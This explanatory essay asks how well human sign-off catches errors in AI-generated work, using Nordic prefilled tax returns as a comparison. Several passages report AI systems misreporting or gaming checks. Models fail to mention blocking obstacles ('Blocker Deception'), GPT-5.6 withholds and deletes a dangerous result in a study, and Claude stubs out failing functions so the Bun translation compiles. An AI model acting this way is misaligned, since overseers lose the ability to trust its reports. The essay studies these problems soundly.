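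Readability may also affect how closely people review a text. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid researchers to edit scientific abstracts for a fictional conference. Researchers who didn't know the source edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. When researchers knew the source, the difference disappeared, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less.

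Other experts accepted the edited AI-written and human-written abstracts at similar rates, so editing less was not necessarily a mistake. Light editing is a problem only if the draft contains something the editor should have changed, and this experiment was not designed to test that.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that code reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. The reviewers may have distrusted the AI-generated code, or it may have had more problems.

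### The detection rates side by side

The table includes only experiments in which the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. It leaves out Lijo's test, in which the reviewers were AI models.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong outputs | Form of bias | Detection rate | Same work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro, in PcMED Project | 20 primary care doctors | 4 of 18 replies | Both | About 33% | Not reported |
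| Qazi and colleagues | 22 doctors given faulty advice | 3 of 6 cases | Commission | About 54–62% diagnosed correctly (estimate) | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology doctors | 92 of 736 decisions | Commission | 34% answered correctly | 52% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | 4 of 7 figures | Commission | 31–82%, by type of error | Not tested |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 planted ratings | Mostly commission | 29–55%, by size of error | No comparable rate |

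These rates are not comparable enough to average or rank. The crowdworkers saw the figure and its source table on the same screen, and the researchers asked them whether the figure was right, whereas the doctors in the first row had to notice a problem without being asked about it. In two rows, the rate is the share of final answers that were right, including answers from doctors who ignored the AI system.

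The kind of error affects how often it is caught at least as much as the reviewer does. In one experiment, the same crowdworkers caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. Only the experiment on patient messages clearly tested omissions, and it included just two. Reviewers can't find an omission by checking what the draft says, so the rates in the table may overstate how often they catch errors in drafts whose main errors are omissions.

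The models have also changed. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, and the dermatologists saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, an older model whose weights anyone can download. When Chanda and colleagues gave several models the same 2,207 dermatology questions without access to sources, Gemma 3 got 23% wrong and GPT-5 got 7% wrong. Better models make fewer errors, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to spot than a misspelled drug name.

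Fewer errors may also make reviewers less alert. In these experiments, between an eighth and more than half of the outputs were wrong. Biro and colleagues suspect that their doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than one in five contained an error. None of the experiments shows how many errors a doctor would catch if only one draft in two hundred contained one.

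## How do taxpayers differ from expert reviewers of AI work?

Taxpayers and professionals catch planted errors at overlapping rates, but their review tasks differ. The tax precedent overstates how well professionals will review AI work where a tax return is easier to check than an AI draft, and understates it where a return is harder to check or taxpayers have less reason to correct it.

### Where the figures and sentences come from

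According to the OECD, reports of income and deductions in Denmark and Sweden carry the name, address and identification number of the employer, bank or other body that made or received the payment. The prefilled return shows the taxpayer these sources and the amounts, and Danes can also open the reports in a digital folder. If the interest on the nurse's notice looks too high, she knows which bank to call.

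The bank also has a reason to get the figure right. When the OECD wrote, Swedish law had no specific penalty for third parties that failed to report, because lawmakers expected their customers to complain and perhaps leave. This pressure works better for deductions than for income, since few people complain when their bank fails to report their income.

A sentence in an AI draft may have no source, because AI systems sometimes hallucinate, stating something false or made up as if it were fact. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its model GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance.

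Even a low error rate can make an invented fact likely in a long draft. If a system invents 2% of its factual statements, and the inventions are independent, about 64% of memos with 50 factual statements contain at least one invention. At 4.2%, 88% do. OpenAI's rate comes from its own test and may not apply to other memos, but a reviewer who relied on the first figure, 4.2%, would have expected about twice as many inventions as one who read the page that evening.

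Citations make a draft easier to check, but the reviewer still has to read the source and decide whether it supports the sentence. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers had sources in front of them. A taxpayer only has to compare two numbers, so the tax precedent overstates how well reviewers can check AI-generated work.

### What the reviewer knows

The nurse knows most of the facts in her return better than anyone else, including where she worked, when she moved and what she borrowed. But a professional reviewing an AI draft may know less about its subject than the system can draw on.

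Software can sometimes check work that the reviewer can't. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, a mathematician who could never have found the proof can still rely on it. A manager who asks for an analysis of the Indonesian cement market has no such program, and if she doesn't know the market, she can't tell a plausible mistake from a correct statement.

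Reviewers of AI work usually know what they wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant it to do. If he is right, users are well placed to notice some of the newest model's mistakes. A manager can tell that an analysis covers the wrong years, just as a nurse can tell that her tax notice lists an employer she left.

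Professionals also tend to know the rules better than taxpayers do. A nurse may not know that selling her car changes the tax treatment of her car loan, but an accountant reviewing an AI-drafted return should. Predictions based on the tax precedent are therefore too pessimistic about errors that a reviewer can catch by knowing her profession's rules or what she needs the work for, though they are too optimistic about specialized content.

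### Figures, prose and code

An employee's return contains at most a few dozen figures, and she can check most of them one at a time against a payslip total or a bank statement. Checking prose one sentence at a time can miss problems with the whole. For example, every sentence in a legal brief can be true while the brief presents a weak argument as settled law.

Code can look right line by line and still be wrong. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives several examples. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. One translated line, which placed an instruction inside a check, looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the instruction runs in every version of the program. In Rust, the compiler removes the whole check from the version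 that users get, so the instruction runs only in the version that developers use for testing. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development failed for some users but worked for the developers.

A reviewer who compared the two lines would have found that they matched. She also had to know how the languages differ, which is harder than checking a wage figure. The tax precedent therefore makes reviewing documents like these look easier than it is. With code, though, the reviewer can run it and see what happens, which she can't do with prose or a tax return.

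### Half a million lines in eleven days

Before the translation, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner supervised the work alone and finished in 11 days, so the system translated about 48,700 lines per day. The Rust version was longer, and the change he approved added 1,009,272 lines, or about 91,800 per day.

Sumner would have had to read more than three lines per second, in eight-hour days, to read all of those. If careful reading covers 300 lines an hour, it would have taken about 3,400 hours, or 420 working days.

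Sumner read much of the code next to the original, but he also spent much of his time checking that other checks worked. Two separate sessions of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to find reasons why it was wrong. Automated tests then ran the program and compared what it did with what it should do. On one operating system, about 60,600 tests made almost 1.4 million such comparisons. Sumner approved the change only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he made sure the tests had really run.

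The tests also took much of the time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the translation in about two days, but none of it compiled. Most of the remaining time went into getting the program to compile, run and pass the tests.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke because of it, or one for every 53,000 added lines. A reviewer reading the whole change at 300 lines an hour would have come across one about every 177 hours, and would still have had to recognize it. Hardly anyone could stay alert for that, so it made sense to rely on tests. But the 19 include only errors that people have found, and Sumner is not a neutral judge of how well the translation went, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

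The tests already existed, and they worked on the new version without translation because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. An office that starts using AI to draft letters has no comparable tests for those letters.

Bun is an extreme case, but a doctor with 30 drafted replies a day is also much busier than a taxpayer with several weeks to check one notice. The tax precedent therefore makes careful review look easier than it is for such reviewers. However, it also understates their chance to learn how reliable the drafts are, because they see drafts far more often. At one return a year, a taxpayer would need 67 years to check the 67 error-free drafts in Lijo's calculation, while a reviewer who checks 20 drafts a day would reach that number on the fourth day.

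But what she learns may soon be out of date. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by early September 2026 and its successor in November. The nurse's employer probably changes its payroll software much less often.

### Who loses when an error gets through

A taxpayer who misses an overcharge pays all of it herself, and one who misses an undercharge usually gains. Professionals who review AI work differ in both respects.

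Expert reviewers seldom profit from an error in the work they check. A doctor gains nothing by sending a patient the wrong advice, so the experiments in which people knowingly kept an income figure that was too low overstate how often she would let an error stand. Some reviewers do gain, such as a consultant whose AI-drafted invoice charges for too many hours. But for most professional work, the better comparison is with errors that cost the taxpayer money.

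On the other hand, a professional often bears only part of the loss from an error but keeps all the time she saves by not checking. Lijo's 4.5% threshold holds only if the reviewer bears the full 600 minutes it takes to fix an error. If her colleagues do nine-tenths of the fixing, she loses only 60 minutes per error, and a 27-minute check saves her time only if more than 45% of briefs are wrong (27 ÷ 60). Her employer still loses 600 minutes per error. At an error rate of 20%, she saves time by skipping the check, but her employer loses an average of 120 minutes per brief to save 27.

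A deadline makes this worse, because the reviewer has more trouble sparing 27 minutes when another draft is due at noon. Professional pride, concern for the client and legal liability all give her reasons to check carefully. Still, the tax precedent is too optimistic a guide to reviewers who bear little of the damage from an error, because a taxpayer bears the full loss when an error costs her money.

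### What happens after approval

Tax returns can still be checked and corrected after the taxpayer accepts them. The OECD found that the Danish tax agency received corrections from third parties every week until April and every two weeks until early October. The agency estimated that 98–99% of them arrived before 15 February, in time for the notice, but an employer who found a wrong wage figure in June could still correct it. The agency can also compare what the taxpayer entered with its own data and reopen the assessment.

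An approved message takes effect at once. If a doctor sends a reply that fails to address a blood clot, the patient may stay at home that night, and a correction months later would be too late to help.

Software can fall into either category. Sumner approved the Bun translation on 14 May but was not yet confident enough to release it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, started using it on 17 June. After the approval, the team went through 11 rounds of security review, and people reviewed about 15 fixes proposed as a result of running a program that feeds Bun unusual inputs. A company that installs an approved change for all its customers the same afternoon gives up the time to make such checks before release.

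The tax precedent therefore understates the harm from errors in messages, but is roughly fair for software that developers release in stages. It may also understate how carefully expert reviewers read. Some taxpayers probably skim their notice because they expect the agency to fix any mistake, whereas a doctor who knows nobody will check her reply again has more reason to read it properly.

### What is missing from the page

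A taxpayer may forget to report income from a rented room, and a lawyer may approve a contract that lacks a necessary caveat. In both cases, every line on the page may be correct, so they can find the omission only if they already know what should be there.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can leave out something that the user is even less likely to know. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report for the new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as the old one, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI adds that extra instructions in Codex,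 its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

Suppose a sales director asks an agent for the company's total sales in five regions. The file for one region is missing, and the agent adds up the other four without saying so. Each regional figure in the report matches its file. The director will notice the gap if she counts the regions, but if the report gives only the total, she can notice it only if she knows roughly what the total should be.

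An AI system can also selectively omit information from its reports. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, told several models that they were research agents who had made and verified a discovery, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Each model had to write a progress report on the discovery and two or three lesser findings, and learned that such reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous discovery out of 93% of its reports and also deleted the result in 57% of the trials. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted it, and always reported the deletion when they did.

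The scenario gave the models a good reason to withhold information, so the 93% can't be generalized to ordinary office work. But the difference between the models matters for review, because a reviewer who reads that the system has deleted a result can ask about it. If she instead receives a tidy report on the lesser findings, she has no reason to suspect anything, and searching the files won't help if the only copy is gone.

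Automated tests can miss omissions too. At one stage of the Bun translation, Sumner wanted all the code to compile, and Claude got it to compile partly by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, and the stand-ins stopped appearing within a few hours.

Another error also got through. The original code calculated the size of a storage block, but the translation used a temporary value of 64, with a comment saying that the real value would follow, and it was never added. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The comment was in plain English but easy to miss among a million added lines, and evidently no test covered a project large enough to exceed the limit.

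Tax returns make omissions somewhat easier to spot. A Danish taxpayer can see when the labelled box for commuting costs is empty, but a letter to a patient has no box marked "urgent symptoms". About half of Danish donors failed to fill in a labelled box for their gifts, and that figure may understate how often reviewers miss gaps that nothing marks. However, many of those donors stood to gain very little. Catching a missed blood clot justifies far more effort than claiming a missed deduction of 100 kroner, and in that respect the Danish figure overstates how often expert reviewers would miss an omission.

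### What if the tax rules were more complicated?

Few Danes or Swedes have to correct much, because third parties report most of what goes on their returns. How much people would have to correct elsewhere depends heavily on the tax system. *Automatic Tax Filing*, by Goodman, Lim and colleagues, used a large sample of 2019 returns to simulate prefilling by the American tax agency, the IRS. It estimated that the IRS could have prefilled 42–48% of returns accurately using only that year's third-party reports and each person's previous return. Accuracy was lower for people with high incomes and higher for those who were unmarried or had fewer dependents.

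In one part of the analysis in *Evidence on Pre-Filled Form 1040s*, Lim (2023) found that 52% of returns had some feature that the IRS would probably have got wrong, and 30% had exactly one. The only problem was self-employment income that didn't match the reports for 8% of all returns, wages that differed from the employer's figure for 5%, and itemized deductions (expenses listed individually instead of taking a standard amount) for 4%. If the IRS had known everyone's marital status and dependents in advance, the success rate would have risen by five percentage points.

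Among Americans with simple returns (single people with no dependents, only wage income and few deductions or credits), 80% of the simulated returns matched what the taxpayer had filed. Wages accounted for 61% of the mismatches, and audit data suggest that the employer's figure was right in about half of those cases. If so, around 86% of the prefilled returns in this group would have been correct, and some taxpayers would have changed a wage figure that was already right.

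A high acceptance rate in the United States would therefore mean something different from a high rate in Denmark. Suppose the IRS sent out prefilled returns, 55% of them were wrong, and taxpayers corrected half of the wrong ones. Taxpayers would accept 72.5% of the returns unchanged, almost exactly the Danish rate for 2006, but 38% of the accepted returns would contain an error.

AI drafts vary at least as much as tax returns do. An appointment confirmation that a system writes from a hospital's calendar resembles a Danish employee's tax notice, because the data are good and there are few rules to apply. A contract for a joint venture is more like the return of an American family with a business and three children. The tax precedent is too favorable a guide to human sign-off on the contract, since the Nordic agencies had solved much of the problem before any taxpayer looked at the form.

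The tax precedent is most likely to overstate how well human sign-off works for long prose that takes effect on approval, and least likely to do so for code with thorough tests and a staged release.

| Feature | Danish or Swedish taxpayer | Expert reviewing an AI draft | How the tax precedent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A named employer, bank or other body | Possibly none | Too hopeful |
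| Knowledge | Knows her own job and loans, but often not the rules | Knows the purpose and the rules, but perhaps not the subject | Too hopeful on specialized content, too gloomy on purpose and rules |
| Form | A few dozen separate figures | Long prose or code | Too hopeful, less so if tests can run the code |
| Volume | One form a year | Many drafts a day | Too hopeful on time, too gloomy on practice |
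| Incentives | Pays for an overcharge, gains from an undercharge | Bears part of the loss, seldom gains from an error | Too hopeful on the size of the stake, too gloomy on honesty |
| Later checks | Agency can correct and reopen | None for a sent message, several for staged software | Too hopeful for messages, roughly fair for staged software |
| Omissions | An empty box with a label, often for a small sum | Nothing marks the gap, and much may depend on it | Too hopeful on noticing, too gloomy on effort |
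| Quality of the draft | Good data and fairly simple rules | Varies with the task | Too hopeful for complex work |

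## Does having to sign make people check, and who answers for a missed error?

A signature on a prefilled return may prompt the taxpayer to check the figures first, and it records whom the tax agency can hold responsible if they are wrong. It can record responsibility without prompting a check, as when people tick a box to accept terms and conditions they haven't read. Denmark requires no signature, and in 2006 a government inquiry recommended the same for Sweden.

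### Sweden's plan for silent acceptance

*Tyst godkännande* ("Silent approval"), a 2006 report by Sweden's tax procedure inquiry, Skatteförfarandeutredningen, proposed that people whose prefilled return was correct and complete should no longer have to send anything back. They would still have to check it, and the inquiry wanted the law to state that duty explicitly instead of only implying it. Anyone whose form never arrived would have to find out what was on it. Business owners would go on filing as before, because the tax agency couldn't know their profits.

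Everyone else who stayed silent would count as having filed the prefilled figures on time, even if the figures were wrong. The inquiry added this rule so that people who stayed silent wouldn't be charged a late fee for a mistake that people who signed could make without one. Suppose a man wrongly believes that a small fee he earned is tax-free. If he signs his incomplete return and sends it in by the deadline, he has filed and owes no late fee. If he stays silent instead, he hasn't filed the return he should have, and without the rule he would owe 1,000 kronor.

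The inquiry mainly wanted to save work. About 3.3 million Swedes had returned their form unchanged that year, 1.5 million of them on paper. A paper return cost the agency about 20 kronor to handle and an electronic one about 5, so it could save 39 million kronor a year if it no longer had to handle these returns. It would save another 3 million on reminders and penalties for people who never filed, although it usually had the figures it needed to tax them.

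Skatteverket commissioned a survey of 1,000 people in the spring of 2006. Of those surveyed, 77% said they were very or fairly likely to go through the figures as before if they no longer had to approve them, and 22% said they were not very or not at all likely to. In a similar survey the year before, 46% expected to check much more carefully and 9% less carefully.

Skatteförfarandeutredningen took these answers as a sign that silent acceptance would not make the tax data worse, but conceded that people might not do what they had said. The answers are weaker evidence than the inquiry allowed, because a person who barely glances at her return can truthfully promise to go through it "as before", and few people like to tell an interviewer that they would stop checking their taxes.

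Even the 22% could matter. Suppose 40% of returns lack something and taxpayers correct half of those. If 22% of taxpayers stopped checking, and they had caught errors as often as everyone else, the share of faulty returns that get corrected would fall from 50% to 39%. The share of all returns that go through with an error would rise from 20% to about 24%.

### Why Swedes still have to approve

Swedish governments had already refused silent acceptance twice. When the tax authority proposed it in 1992, the minister responsible answered that a taxpayer must feel he stands behind the figures, including those the agency has filled in. He thought only a signed form could achieve this, and he accepted the extra work and delay it involved.

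The second refusal came in 2001. Some of the bodies the government consulted had argued that people feel more responsible if they have to sign. The government agreed that this feeling was valuable, and added that it helps people understand and accept a surcharge or a conviction if their return is wrong. It was defending both purposes of the signature. But the same bill dropped the requirement to file "on honor and conscience", the words that had made the signature a solemn promise.

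Neither government offered evidence that signing made returns more accurate. Sweden also already had a tax procedure that didn't require approval. Since 1996, homeowners who receive a proposed tax valuation of their house have had no duty to approve it, or even to correct mistakes in it.

One of the 2006 inquiry's experts, the tax lawyer Kerstin Nyquist, dissented from its report. She thought it unreasonable to impose a surcharge without even a reminder on somebody who had taken no action, when the state stood to lose no tax. Her example was a person who sells shares and doesn't report what they cost. The agency then uses a standard formula that can make the seller's tax too high but never too low. The seller already risked a surcharge under the existing rules, and silent acceptance would keep that risk but remove the reminder.

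Nyquist also doubted that the reform would save much, because people who approved electronically cost the agency very little and their number was growing every year. The inquiry's figures support her. If the 1.5 million paper filers had switched to electronic approval, the agency would have saved 22.5 million of the 39 million kronor without any change in the law. She argued that taxpayers wouldn't gain much either, because the hard part for them is understanding the rules.

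The proposal was to take effect in 2008, but Parliament never enacted it. Håkansson, a Social Democratic member of Parliament, asked for it again in a motion, *Tyst godkännande av deklarationer* (2015), and once more in the next session. In 2026 Skatteverket still requires Swedes to approve their returns, though they can do so by text message or telephone. The most likely explanation is that electronic approval made the requirement so little trouble that the old objection of principle was enough to block the change. Electronic approval also made approving so easy that the requirement may no longer prompt much thought.

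### Comparing the two countries

No study appears to compare error rates under silent acceptance and active approval. The Danish random audits have no published Swedish twin.

Comparing the raw acceptance rates in Denmark and Sweden doesn't show whether having to act makes people more likely to correct a return. According to Skatteförfarandeutredningen, Denmark sent out about 4.0 million simplified returns in 2005, and just over 2.7 million people, or 68%, sent nothing back. In Sweden, 48% of the returns filed in 2006 contained no additions. However, the Swedish figure includes 1.2 million business owners, who always have to add their profits, while the Danish one leaves them out. Among the 5.8 million other Swedish filers, the share was about 57%, which reduces the gap between the countries from 20 percentage points to about 11.

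That still leaves a gap of 11 points, but the countries also differed in which deductions they prefilled, how they taxed houses and shares, and how many people had something to add. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A difference in error rates would be just as hard to interpret today, since Denmark locks wages and most other reported figures and Sweden pays early refunds to people who change nothing.

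The Finnish results come closer to an answer, but Finns with a prefilled return could also file by doing nothing, while those with a blank form had to send it in. Some deductions may therefore have gone unclaimed on prefilled returns because of silent acceptance, not prefilling. To separate the two effects, a tax agency could send identical prefilled returns to two randomly chosen groups, require only one group to approve them, and audit both.

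### The research on signing and honesty

Psychologists once seemed to have shown that signing a form makes people report more honestly, but only if they sign before filling it in. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) described three experiments. In one, participants solved number puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form modelled on a tax return. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom.

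The most persuasive result came from outside the laboratory, from an American car insurer whose customers had to report their mileage and paid more if they drove more. Customers who signed at the top of the form reportedly declared about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom. Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, so several government agencies tried it.

In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including all five of the original researchers, reported six further experiments in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. Five tested the idea in new ways on 4,559 people, and the sixth repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. Signing first had no effect on honesty in any of them.

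In 2021 three researchers who write the blog Data Colada examined the insurance data and concluded that somebody had fabricated them. Customers were as likely to have driven 45,000 miles as 12,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Real mileage clusters around typical distances and tails off gradually. The journal *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper that September.

A field experiment with more than 600,000 Guatemalan taxpayers also found no effect. In *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017) changed the security check that people had to complete before filing a tax return online. Some had to declare that they would be honest, and others saw a message about penalties or public services. None of the versions changed the average amount of tax declared.

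None of this shows that signing is useless. The two papers on signing first tested where the signature goes, and all three studies were about honesty. Whether signing makes people check more carefully is a separate question, because a taxpayer can honestly sign a return containing an error she has overlooked. The closest evidence on that question is van Dijk's experiment, in which people who had to confirm each line became more accurate only on returns that overstated their tax.

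### What a Dane risks by saying nothing

A signature can also settle who answers for a mistake, but Danish law does this without one. According to Skatteförfarandeutredningen's account of the rules in 2006, a Dane who had filed nothing and received an assessment that was too low had to tell the agency within four weeks. If she deliberately or through gross negligence failed to do so, she risked a fine, and if she meant to evade tax, up to 18 months in prison. She paid nothing extra for a late correction, because the agency treated it as a request to reconsider the assessment.

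Denmark's old Tax Control Act exempted taxpayers from the penalty provisions if a locked figure, which they could not change, was wrong and made their tax too low. A judgment published by Danmarks Domstole, the Danish courts, quotes this rule. The current act should lead to a similar result, because taxpayers no longer have to report what an independent third party must report.

Suppose the employer of the nurse in Odense underreports her wages by 20,000 kroner. At a marginal tax rate of 40%, she pays 8,000 kroner less than she owes. If the agency discovers the mistake, she can expect to pay the missing 8,000, but she should not face a penalty for leaving the figure alone, because the wage is in a locked box. The employer might face one. According to *Skattekontrolloven med kommentarer*, the authorities can punish a missing report as severely as a false one, and if the employer intended someone's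 tax to be too low, the penalty can be prison and an additional fine equal to the tax evaded.

Now suppose that her wages are right but she has left out 20,000 kroner of taxable rent from a spare room. The state again loses 8,000 kroner, and her notice looks just as complete. But this time nobody else had to report the money, so the duty was hers. If she knew the rent was taxable, she committed an offense by not reporting it.

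In Denmark, then, a taxpayer is liable roughly for the errors she could have corrected. When the tax agency stopped letting her edit the wage figures on her return, it also removed the threat of punishment if they are wrong.

### What a Swede risks by approving

Swedish law leaves more of the responsibility with the taxpayer. If she approves a return that is wrong or leaves out something she had to report, Skatteverket can impose a surcharge (*skattetillägg*). The ordinary rate is still 40% of the tax the state would have lost, as given in Skatteförfarandeutredningen.

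The inquiry also considered a case in which an employer pays 50,000 kronor but mistakenly reports 30,000, so the prefilled return shows the lower figure. The taxpayer had a duty to correct it even though she didn't supply it, and the agency can base the surcharge on the missing 20,000. If she is the nurse in Uppsala and pays 30% tax, she owes 6,000 kronor in extra tax and a surcharge of 2,400.

Several exceptions protect her, most of them for errors that the agency could have caught:

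- If the employer sends a correct report in time, she owes no surcharge, because the agency could have corrected the return from that report.
- In 2006 the rate was 10% if the agency could have found the error in other data normally available to it. Regeringen's *Prop. 2010/11:165*, the bill for the present Tax Procedure Act, proposed no surcharge at all in such cases.
- The agency must reduce or cancel the surcharge if the mistake was excusable or the full amount would be unreasonable.

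The latest wording of the law, which applies from 1 April 2026, follows the same idea. Under the official statute book (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), a figure does not count as incorrect if the agency could reach the right decision from it and the other information that someone has supplied or approved. It also does not count as incorrect if it obviously cannot serve as the basis for a decision. Matre and Anderson explain in *Penalty tax on digital errors* that the agency then has to investigate, and the taxpayer avoids the surcharge whatever caused the mistake.

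The two lawyers contrast this with a Norwegian case. An employee of the company Caiano chose the wrong option in a drop-down menu, so the company's return mistakenly deducted 155.6 million Norwegian kroner. The tax authorities imposed a penalty of 6.85 million kroner, but Norway's Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that the company did not have to pay it. The majority compared the click to a slip of the pen and thought that any ordinarily careful official would have seen that something was wrong. The minority thought that choosing from a menu takes several deliberate steps and so looks like a conscious choice. A person who approves an AI draft also leaves a record of clicks, and a court would have similar difficulty working out from them what she had read.

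How a taxpayer accepts the figures can also affect her criminal liability. The Swedish inquiry thought that a taxpayer who silently accepted a wrong return would probably not have made a false statement under criminal law, because she had made no statement. Prosecutors could then charge her only with intentionally failing to report, whereas a person who actively files a false return can commit a crime through gross negligence. The inquiry was not worried by this difference because the surcharge would still apply.

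However, Skatteverket may never discover the 20,000 kronor. The inquiry admitted that the agency would in principle have to audit the employer or the taxpayer, or hear of the mistake from someone else. The nurse gains 6,000 kronor if nobody finds the error and loses 2,400 if somebody does. If she knows about it and cares only about money, she will correct it only when she thinks the chance of discovery is above 71% (6,000 ÷ 8,400). Most people are more honest than this, but the surcharge alone gives them little reason to correct such an error.

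The surcharge gives people even less reason to look for an error they haven't noticed. If the chance of discovery is 5%, missing an error of this size adds an expected surcharge of 120 kronor, and only in years when the return contains an error.

A taxpayer who finds a mistake later can still avoid the surcharge by correcting the return on her own initiative. According to Skatteverket's *Rätta en oriktig uppgift på eget initiativ*, she then pays the missing tax with interest, and a court can't convict her of a tax crime. She can correct returns going back six years. It is too late once she has reason to think the agency has found the error or will find it, for example because it has asked her about it.

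If Skatteverket announces a general check on its website, taxpayers can still correct their returns without a surcharge until the end of the second month after the announcement. In one of its examples, the agency announces on 9 March that it will look at sales of certain shares. Emma reports her profit on 14 May and escapes the surcharge, while Anna reports hers on 3 June and may have to pay it. A cynical taxpayer could wait for such an announcement before confessing, but without the rule, someone who discovered a mistake after filing would have good reason to hide it.

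### What EU law requires of human reviewers

Tax law builds on a duty that taxpayers have always had, but for AI-generated work, lawmakers first have to decide what the person signing off is supposed to do.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of possible automation bias. Another article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

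The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Most use of AI to draft emails, contracts and code probably falls outside the high-risk category.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained in AI, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could train its reviewers about the bias and never learn how many errors they miss. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who would each catch half of the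 false matches will catch three-quarters between them if neither influences the other, but only half if the second trusts the first.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Because the rule covers only fully automated decisions, an organization might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

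In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them. Human review has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient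 "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract.

The presence of a person at the bank therefore doesn't by itself remove SCHUFA's responsibility. The judgment is hard to apply in practice, because a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that nobody checks. To find out whether a loan officer checks the files, a court would have to know what the officer does when the score is wrong.

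### Does liability make reviewers careful, or only easy to blame?

The case for holding the reviewer responsible is that it gives her more reason to check. In Lijo's example, if a reviewer bears a tenth of the loss from a missed error, checking saves her time only when more than 45% of briefs are wrong. If her employer or a court makes her bear half the loss, the threshold falls to 9%. Liability also gives her a reason to resist a manager who wants to rush the draft out.

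Some experimental evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they have to answer for their work. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Participants who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer unreported problems. But explaining oneself to a researcher is milder than facing a lawsuit, and the participants had the instruments they needed to catch the errors. Lawyers have kept filing invented citations in court despite a growing number of sanctions.

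Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that sign-off can do harm even when everyone follows the rules. He compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on what people can do, and concludes that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. Worse, he argues, the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, and then to blame the overseer when the system fails.

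For example, suppose an office would never send out unreviewed letters from a system that gets 10% of them wrong. Its managers approve the system because an employee will sign off on each letter. She catches half of the errors, so 5% of the letters clients receive are wrong. If the managers had insisted on a system good enough to run without review, with an error rate of, say, 2%, clients would have received fewer wrong letters even with nobody signing off.

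Elish (2019) named the second half of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person with little control over a technology who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

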